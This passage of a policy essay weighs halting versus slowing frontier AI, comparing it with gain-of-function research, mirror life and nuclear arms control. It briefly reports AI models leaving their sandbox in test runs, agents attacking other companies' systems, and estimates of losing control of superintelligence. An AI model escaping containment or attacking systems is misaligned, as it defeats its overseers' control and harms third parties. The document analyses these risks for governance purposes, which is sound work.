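A halt in one country may let others who take less care gain the lead. Ball called it "a really big cost" for the United States to slow down while others did not. Amodei warns, in a September essay quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that US companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he thinks, they could enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. According to Bauschard, Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead.

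Suppose that only the first system of its kind matters, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent if a careful country builds it and 3 percent if a careless rival does. If the careful country halts alone, the risk is 3 percent multiplied by the chance that the rival finishes during the halt, so halting reduces the danger only if that chance is below one in three. While the careful country is well ahead, the chance is close to zero and a short halt adds almost no risk. Bostrom likewise thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one where the frontrunner gives up some of its lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In early 2026 he thought any such lead was a few months, which would be too short for most of the research that a safety case for superintelligence seems to need.

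Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the idea of a lead too vague to settle policy. One country may have the best model while another has more robots, factories and electricity, and a rival may surpass that model a month later. He also points out a tension in Amodei's essay, which treats advanced AI as something that could escape human control but assumes it would obey the Chinese government. A large US lead might also provoke the conflict it is supposed to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed US companies were close to human-level AI.

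Tegmark thinks countries can win the race for economic and military strength with tools they control. He distinguishes this from the race to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he calls a suicide race. He doesn't expect China's rulers to enter the second race, because they would not permit a company to build something that might overthrow them. His evidence includes a story he heard from Elon Musk, who in 2023 told senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. The officials looked unhappy, and China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. A secondhand account of one meeting is thin support for a prediction about how a government will act. The incentive he describes is real, but it doesn't apply to a government that thinks it can control the system.

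An international agreement would remove much of the problem if countries kept to it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, including research on better algorithms. Bostrom describes a more limited agreement in which the United States and China, if neither was far ahead, would both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centers were idle. Amodei's plan ends with democracies trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline falls far short of data center inspections. Until something closer to inspections exists, the case for a halt by one country depends on how far ahead it is, and the case for a long halt depends on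 other countries joining.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei's two essays are the most prominent argument for a middle course. In September he wrote that AI companies must slow down, though not necessarily halt training, so that safety work can keep pace. He thought that if researchers had an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, this could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He also objects to treating the risk as fixed, like the odds in a roll of dice, because it depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models.

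Amodei's main proposal would require a wait before anyone could use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes passages from the November essay in which he suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which an agency could lengthen substantially. That comes close to the adjustable speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. For now, Anthropic has committed to a wait of 14 days.

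Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argued that a driver who doesn't know where the edge is has to stop the car. After reading the November essay, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. If people lose the ability to stop AI six model generations after it begins to improve itself, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days.

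Eighty-four days is far short of the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Waits of 60 to 90 days over the same six generations would total 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower end of that range. But Häggström says Amodei won't adopt the longer waits unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. However, one company stopping alone might not delay it much if a less careful competitor would get there first.

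As the fog comparison shows, slowing down has no value in itself. If the danger begins at some unknown point within the next ten improvements, a company that makes them at half the speed will still reach it. The company has twice as long between improvements, but this helps only if people use the time to find out where the danger begins or to make harm less likely. A full halt keeps everyone safe from that danger while the halt lasts, but afterward the company faces the same uncertainty unless somebody has learned something in the meantime.

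The choice between slowing and stopping depends largely on whether developers would get a warning. Amodei has some evidence that they would, since the failures of 2026 came before any catastrophe. Häggström can answer that nobody knows how many improvements separate such failures from one that people can't recover from, and that if AI is speeding up its own development, the last few may come very quickly. A company that slows down is relying on noticing the danger within a single step, so the case for stopping is stronger when less is known about how big the next step will be.

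Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The irreversibility reply would reverse the burden of proof, so the company would have to stop until it could show that building AI safely was possible.

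## The comparison with gain-of-function research

Tegmark thinks societies already accept the irreversibility reply in biology. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, and the disputed experiments could make it more transmissible or deadly. In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark called the pursuit of self-improving AI "digital gain-of-function research". He said it made no sense to regulate the biological kind but have no binding rules for the digital kind.

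Tegmark began with COVID-19. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that five years after the pandemic began there was no definitive evidence for or against a laboratory origin. Tegmark's argument requires only some probability that the virus came from a laboratory. If research did cause the pandemic, neither the scientists nor their university could compensate for millions of deaths. For that reason, he said, governments require high-security laboratories and advance approval. AI companies, meanwhile, were openly excited about building automated AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes runaway self-improvement as a point of no return, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

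This is an argument from consistency, so it depends on what the rules in biology are. Those rules have been weaker than Tegmark's summary suggests, and they have changed often.

### Fifteen years of pauses and reviews

In late 2011 two teams reported that they had made a deadly bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The United States had no general policy on such experiments, so nobody had needed to show beforehand that they were safe or worthwhile. A federal advisory board with no power over the journals first recommended omitting some details from the papers. In March 2012 it reversed that recommendation for both papers, by 12 votes to 6 in one case. By then the two lead authors and 37 colleagues had agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause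 lasted a year, and the same researchers decided when to end it.

In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had funded the studies, introduced seven criteria that new proposals of this type had to meet. Among them were that no safer method could answer the question and that the risks to laboratory workers and the public were manageable. Epstein thinks the most important criterion is that the virus could arise in nature, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never appear outside a laboratory, studying it protects no one, and the research itself is the only likely source of an outbreak.

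In 2014, leading government laboratories reported several accidents, including the contamination of a mild flu sample with the deadly strain. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, which included the leaders of both flu studies, answered that the work was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to assess accurately.

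On October 17, 2014, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project only by finding that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Proof that an experiment was safe was not grounds for exemption. For all other projects, the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. HHS adopted one in December 2017, but other agencies never did, so they remained under the pause.

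The 2017 framework put the burden of proof on the applicant again. A proposal had to come from a team able to do the work safely, offer benefits that justified its risks, and concern a pathogen that was a credible source of a future pandemic. In seven years HHS reviewed only four proposals. It approved the first two, both frozen since 2014, after changes that reduced the risks and increased the benefits. It funded only the less dangerous parts of the third and rejected the fourth. So some applicants met the test. But they had to show that the benefits were worth the risk, which is much easier than showing that the chance of catastrophe is below a numerical limit.

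The small number of reviews surprised people who had helped to write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might produce enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Epstein reasons that either many of the 63 misunderstood the definition or most of this research never reached the reviewers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided that a grant supporting coronavirus research in Wuhan did not fall under the 2014 pause or the 2017 framework. It instead required the work to stop if an altered virus grew much better than the original. Critics disputed the decision for years. A strict rule requiring proof of safety can still have little effect if the people it covers, or the agency that funds them, decide when it applies.

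A May 2024 policy widened the definition and removed exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance, but it also dropped the No Blue Sky principle. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order that called for a revised or new policy within 120 days and an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments that July. According to Reason (2025), even critics of gain-of-function research faulted the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

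The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, if serious harm to society could follow. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. Applicants cannot get an exception by presenting a good safety plan. If a project is borderline, the applicant must convince an independent board that it will stay outside the prohibited class, and must stop at once if it seems to be entering it. A footnote leaves some room for argument, since it calls for possible medical benefits to be weighed against the harm.

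Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November and that infectious disease experts feared it would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous work continues until agencies have their new procedures in place. Scientists seeking a decision have therefore had to wait for officials to write the rules, even if they might have offered evidence that their work was safe.

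### Two estimates 40 million times apart

The scientists who asked for a halt in 2014 wanted the risks quantified. In *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argued for a moratorium until there was a "rigorous, objective, and credible" process for assessing the risk, but they did not require the assessment to reach a particular result. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had already set out the ethical case in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They drew on the Nuremberg Code, the postwar statement of research ethics, for the principle that an experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits that offset the risk and that no safer method could provide.

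The risk estimate began with American records from 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections among staff of laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. One laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for a year. That gives roughly a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.01 to 0.12 percent that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year. If the pandemic killed between 1 and 60 percent of the people it infected, the expected toll would range from about 2,000 to more than a million deaths per laboratory-year of this work.

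Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two flu studies, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He started from the same records, adjusted them for the precautions at his own laboratory in Rotterdam, and concluded that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

The two calculations differ by a factor of about 40 million because of a series of adjustments that each look modest.

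| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk divided by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people have access, instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Laboratory records |
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | 4 | Counts four infections as fewer than one |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Staff are vaccinated | 3 | Effectiveness of ordinary flu vaccine |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
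| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing related studies |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for how well individual safety measures work, and he called his assumptions conservative. Each figure is plausible alone, but multiplying them assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The drugs and the quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Together they divide the risk by 500 if staff always notice, but by only about 80 if staff miss 1 exposure in 100.

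In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected to the starting figure. Fouchier had divided infections by the number of people with access to laboratories, some of whom may seldom go in. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred to count hours of work. Certain NIH laboratories had recorded 3 infections in 634,500 hours, or about a 1 percent risk for every 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. That is about 700 times the rate per person that Fouchier started with. A record of no virus infections does not show that the risk is very low either, because by the statistical rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044. That is 0.15 percent, only slightly lower than the 0.2 percent they had started with. They added that viruses had infected laboratory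 workers in several other countries and that most such infections go unreported.

In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) gave an illustrative figure of 3 in 100,000 for the chance that an infection escapes and causes a pandemic. This is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's. Fouchier (2015) replied that American and Dutch inspectors had audited his facility, and that most of the safety arguments against his work applied equally to research on natural pathogens.

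Whether this research would meet a limit such as the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for some AI risks depends on which calculation is used. Lipsitch and Inglesby's method puts a laboratory doing this work at least tenfold over the limit, while Fouchier's puts his own laboratory below it by a factor of more than 300,000. The formula from Ord and colleagues partly resolves this disagreement by allowing for a mistake in the argument itself. Suppose a regulator is 99 percent confident in Fouchier's calculation but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the lowest estimate from his critics is right. The risk is then about one in a million per year, which is more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure but still within the limit. If the regulator were only 80 percent confident in Fouchier's calculation, the risk would exceed the limit.

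AI developers would face the same disputes with less data. The three cases in which Anthropic's models left the sandbox come to about one in every 47,000 test runs. Nobody has established whether the right denominator is runs, hours, models or opportunities to escape, and the choice could change the rate as much as it did for the laboratories. A developer could also reach a tiny risk estimate by multiplying the effects of several safeguards, as Fouchier did. A regulator could limit this by deciding in advance which records count and how much an untested safeguard can lower the estimate. Otherwise the developer will make those choices, and Fouchier's paper shows how much they can change the result even when an expert makes them honestly.

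More analysis did not produce agreement in biology either. A contractor delivered the government's formal study of risks and benefits in 2016, and HHS lifted its pause the next year. Yet a 2023 editorial, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, says the controversy "was never resolved". Officials could end the pause while scientists still disagreed, because the condition for lifting it was a new policy. The Statement on Superintelligence requires broad scientific consensus before its prohibition is lifted, so a similar dispute could keep the prohibition in force indefinitely. Affirmative safety is more likely to produce a decision, because a regulator can rule on the evidence without persuading everyone.

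### Mirror life

Scientists came closer to the irreversibility reply when they considered mirror organisms, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala and 37 colleagues warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, which could then spread and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They advised against creating such an organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

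Their advice puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, sets a high standard and accepts that the work may never happen. It also came before anyone could make a mirror organism, whereas the flu dispute started after the experiments were complete. The existing rules probably would not have covered mirror organisms. Epstein pointed out that the 2024 policy applied to changes to existing pathogens but not to new pathogens that weren't derived from existing ones, and mentioned mirror organisms as one possible source. A footnote in the July 2026 policy closed the gap by counting the creation of mirror organisms as an enhancement of harmful effects, so the warning became a federal funding prohibition in about 19 months.

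That prohibition omits the scientists' exception for compelling evidence. An applicant might still argue that the definition requires a possibility of serious harm to society, and that a particular organism poses none. The evidence would have to come from theory or from mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, because the rule forbids making the organism to test it. A developer who must prove an AI system safe before training it has much the same problem.

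Mirror life is the better precedent for the logic of the reply, but a poor guide to how much a halt would give up. Nobody sells mirror bacteria, no country depends on them, and scientists can study mirror molecules without building a living cell. The boundary is also fairly clear, since a cell either reproduces or does not. Tegmark wants a similar boundary between controllable AI tools and superintelligence, but a tool may cross it gradually, as each version does more of the work of designing the next. Halting work on superintelligence would therefore probably mean giving up much more than halting work on mirror life, and it needs a correspondingly stronger case.

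### How far the likeness to AI holds

Ball agreed with Tegmark about lawsuits, so his reply concerned when governments should intervene. He noted that AI models trained on genetic sequences can already imitate the evolution of more dangerous viruses, so a literal form of digital gain-of-function research exists. But because software is so hard to regulate, he would rather control the physical chokepoints between a design and a pathogen, and he thinks AI makes screening DNA orders more urgent. He compared AI models to computers and software. He said all of these have undoubtedly killed many people, but computers and software are so general that governments regulate particular uses of them instead.

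US policy follows Ball on this. Under the July 2026 rules, researchers may still do purely computational work, including designing new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign organization or person the government considers a concern. The prohibition applies once someone proposes to make the dangerous agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy does not bar funding for biological research that uses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

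This approach makes sense for pathogens because a design on a computer infects nobody. It fits self-improving AI much less well because when a company lets a model improve its successor, running the software is the experiment, and there is no later step at a laboratory or DNA supplier where it could be stopped. The agents that attacked other companies' systems in 2026 needed only a network connection. Training a frontier model does require chips and data centers, so someone could accept Ball's preference for physical control and still want approval before a large training run. His objection would then be more about where to apply controls than about whether to require prior approval.

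A bigger difference is that AI has many more uses. The flu studies involved a few laboratories asking a narrow question, and their benefits were mostly knowledge and better preparation for a pandemic. Halting even that work might lead to more deaths. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3.3 percent a year. If one laboratory's work reduced that chance by a hundredth, to 3.27 percent, it would remove about as much risk as Lipsitch and Inglesby thought a laboratory created. Stopping frontier models would give up far more benefits. Tegmark can reply that his comparison covers self-improvement and superintelligence, not every AI product. A rule would then need to define the dangerous activity.

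Biologists found such a definition hard to write. "Gain of function" can describe any change that gives an organism a new property, and Epstein attributes a shouting match at a 2021 Senate hearing partly to this ambiguity. Senator Rand Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Anthony Fauci, who directed the federal infectious disease institute, used it only for work that required special review. Applied literally to AI, the term would cover nearly every training run, since training is meant to give a model new abilities. Starting in 2016, the government's biosecurity advisers recommended defining the covered research by the properties of the pathogen it would produce rather than by a list of starting organisms. A corresponding AI rule would cover models based on their expected capabilities rather than a fixed threshold of computing power.

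Some researchers objected that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties in advance, because otherwise the experiment would be unnecessary. Ball made a similar complaint about having to prove an AI system safe before building it. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether anyone should have done it. A reviewer has to work with reasonable expectations, which later US policies define as outcomes that relevant experts would consider more than trivially likely. This is a good answer to the claim that prior review is impossible, but it does not show that experts can predict a new AI model's abilities well enough to enforce a strict limit.

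The No Blue Sky principle is awkward for companies that say they must build powerful AI to learn how to control it. Superintelligence will not arise naturally, so their own work might be the only source of the danger they want to study. They can answer that a rival will build it anyway. The 2017 policy left room for that kind of reasoning, since it accepted any credible source of a future pandemic, not just natural evolution. The strength of this answer depends on how likely the rival is to succeed, which also determines whether one country should halt alone.

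The comparison is weakest as a legal precedent. The US policies from 2012 to 2026 control research mainly through federal money. Epstein explains that the executive branch cannot apply such a policy to privately funded work without authority from Congress, and a 2022 law covered only federally funded research. Under the latest policy, institutions that receive federal funds must also report any privately funded work of this kind, but those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. Separate laws regulate certain dangerous pathogens regardless of who funds the work, but a private laboratory can still fall outside the reviews that make gain-of-function research look like a model for AI. Ball gives the example of a company that released genetically engineered mouth bacteria, meant to prevent cavities for life, without consulting the Food and Drug Administration,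 because the law treated them as probiotics.

Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so a rule that withheld research grants would hardly affect it. To require AI companies to get the prior approval Tegmark wants, Congress would have to go further than it has for most gain-of-function research. The restrictions on that research show that the US government will stop funding work it considers too dangerous, but they provide much less evidence that it will forbid a profitable industry to do such work with the industry's own money.

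### Who decides which biology is too dangerous

The comparison became a practical dispute in September 2026, because an AI company had begun judging whether biologists' work was dangerous. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Honigsbaum (2026) writes in *Regulate or die!* that one of the five cases the company described concerned the spread of bird flu between mammals, the subject of the 2011 dispute.

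Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, called many of the examples basic research with scary-sounding names. In remarks to *Science* that Honigsbaum quotes, he said he worried about companies deciding which research is dangerous, because "then they can just shut it down". But Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who had reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples" in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

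Andersen's concern would apply even if Anthropic judged all five cases correctly. Under the July 2026 policy, members of the federal review board must have no conflicts of interest, and the board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Anthropic acted by choice. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required the company to block anyone, so another company could have allowed the same requests. The episode also qualifies Ball's claim that model-level control is very difficult. A company that has not published its model's weights can refuse users, including privately funded or foreign scientists whom US grant rules would not cover.

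Another virologist, Angela Rasmussen, used Tegmark's comparison to criticize the AI companies. Her satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026) retells their recent incidents as if viruses had leaked from competing laboratories, spread abroad and infected the government of Australia, while the laboratories went on regulating themselves. She contrasted this with real virology, which operates under institutional, local and federal rules, and said that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". In September she had accused AI companies of raising fears about imaginary bioweapons to keep regulators away from their products.

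Rasmussen describes virology as more tightly controlled than the history of US policy suggests, and her satire does not show that an escaped AI agent is as dangerous as an escaped virus. Still, she and Tegmark both think AI laboratories face too little outside control, though they disagree about how frightening virology is. Her complaint supports independent oversight of AI companies, which is a weaker requirement than the one the irreversibility reply is meant to justify. An outside inspector could investigate leaks and order repairs without requiring anyone to prove that the next model is safe before its release.

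## The comparison with nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Nuclear technology is the other field in which Tegmark thinks societies already accept the irreversibility reply. In the debate that Shapira hosted, he used both weapons and reactors to support the same demand on AI developers, but the rules for the two differ. No private person may own a nuclear weapon. A utility may build a reactor once a regulator is satisfied that it will be safe enough. The check before the first bomb test in 1945 was different again, because the physicists who had built the bomb tried to prove to themselves that it would not set fire to the atmosphere.

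### A ban on weapons and a license for plutonium

Tegmark asked Ball to imagine supermarkets selling hydrogen bombs. When he said that some people would survive even a nuclear war, he was referring to calculations that, in the worst case, a war with Russia would kill about 99 percent of Americans, mostly through starvation, and leave some 3 million alive. He added that he is not allowed to start new plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, however sincerely he promises to be careful.

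His two examples are regulated differently. Federal law makes it a crime for a private person to make or possess an atomic weapon and offers no license, so the burden of proof never comes up. Evidence about safety catches and guards would not help, because the weapon is most dangerous when it works as intended. The rule for plutonium is a conditional prohibition with the burden of proof on the applicant, who may hold it under license after satisfying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about security, accounting and accident prevention. MIT itself has operated a licensed research reactor since 1958.

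The hydrogen bomb example therefore supports only part of Tegmark's position. It shows that governments sometimes act before the first disaster, which Ball had already accepted for some extreme risks. It doesn't show that a company should get permission once it has made its case, so Tegmark needs the plutonium example to support that claim.

International treaties on nuclear weapons work like bans. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs for the time being, while the other members promise never to acquire one. A state can't get an exemption by proving that it would guard its weapons well. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, comes closest to allowing an exemption. Its members may ask a review conference to consider allowing underground explosions for peaceful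 purposes, such as excavation. Even if a member showed that an explosion was safe, every member at the conference would have to agree to allow it, and the members would then have to amend the treaty in a way that ruled out any military benefit.

Three features of nuclear weapons made them easier to ban than AI would be. First, they have almost no civilian use. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried using nuclear explosions for engineering and gave up. Under the threshold formula, a benefit near zero puts the highest acceptable risk near zero, so legislators could forbid private bombs without estimating the probability of an accident. The benefits of AI are large, so legislators can't skip that estimate for AI.

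The materials for nuclear weapons are also scarce. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and producing that much takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which are hard to hide. Finally, governments owned the technology from the start. A 1946 law gave the US government ownership of all fissile material in the country, and private companies could not own any until 1964. The ban on private nuclear weapons closed no existing business, whereas private companies own most frontier AI and have already spent enormous sums on it.

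### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has applied the weapons model to AI in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty annotated with precedents from arms control, chiefly the NPT. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

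The 2025 draft bars member countries from developing superintelligence or permitting activities that materially advance toward it. Its main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
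| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The upper limit equals Miotti's 2023 moratorium threshold, and companies had passed it well before the treaty was published. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Sixteen H100 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect many small companies and university laboratories but few individuals.

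Under the draft, members must also assume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorization was aiming for superintelligence. An accused developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had proved this intention.

Unlike the NPT, the agreement is supposed to end. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, an established consensus holds that their methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring. They think this could take decades, and they leave the exact conditions open. The United States and China would form the initial executive council, and each would have a veto, so either could block a loosening of the limits regardless of the evidence of safety. The plan is formally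 a conditional prohibition, but a developer could do little to satisfy the conditions.

The plan treats AI chips as the equivalent of plutonium. The comparison is reasonable today because frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make, but it will become less accurate as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or about 59,000 over ten years. The amount of plutonium in a bomb is set by physics and hardly changes. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and to have governments track the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do this research.

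The NPT has also survived the spread of nuclear weapons to four countries outside it, because a country can own a bomb for decades without using it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea joined but left before acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere would be as dangerous as a large nuclear exchange, so their treaty could not survive a similar failure. Its members would have to help stop outsiders from building one, or at least not get in the way. They would begin with export controls and sanctions, and the treaty allows stronger measures if those fail.

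Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge the drawbacks of a treaty, including lost benefits, the end of the American lead, damage to financial markets and some risk of authoritarian abuse. Their argument that a treaty is better than a licensing system is weaker. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* finds the same weakness in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues for the danger much more fully than for a treaty as the best response or for adopting one immediately. Scher and colleagues do address the timing, arguing that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model and that once one exists, governments would have to police everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models. They object to licensing because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, but a regulator who doesn't know how to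 make a system safe can still refuse to approve it. The better argument for a treaty is that one country's regulator can't block a system in another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's safety check is much closer to what the irreversibility reply would require. In 1942, when about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley to discuss the bomb, Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, releasing more heat and possibly spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, recalled in a 1991 interview, published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and went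 to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the more thorough calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602. A fire spreads only if burning material releases heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they lacked data, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worst. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched and that each reaction would release the most energy possible.

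Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required burning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material with perfect efficiency. The bomb tested in New Mexico in July 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

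The word "likely" reflects real uncertainty. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the report leaves a "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way that the analysis did not cover. The report also describes further work as highly desirable, because its argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. It was written a year after the test, though Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the matter beforehand.

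This case bears on Ball's objection that developers can't prove a negative. The physicists came close to proving one before any bomb existed, because the danger had one known mechanism with few steps and because energy is conserved. Konopinski and his coauthors did not need to know exactly how nitrogen behaves, since they could assume the worst and still find a margin of safety. AI researchers have no such mechanism to analyze for loss of control, and no conserved quantity that would limit a model's abilities.

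Tegmark has tried to quantify the risk anyway. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the source of the 92 percent failure rate he mentioned to Ball, he and his students call the probability that people lose control of superintelligence the "Compton constant". The name comes from a story about how much risk of igniting the atmosphere Compton would accept.

### What risk Compton accepted, and who decided

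The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. By her account, he said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, and he had set a limit on the risk in advance. The calculated risk came out slightly below that limit. Later writers disagree on the number.

| Source | Compton's figure |
|---|---|
| Kent | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Horgan | 1 in 3,000,000 |
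| *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* | 3 in 100,000 |

The highest of these is 90 times the lowest. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million, as Kent does. But LA-602 contains no probability, nor any result from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large. In the 1970s Bethe had written that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Kent is less sure, because Compton never corrected an article that made it look as if he had risked human extinction.

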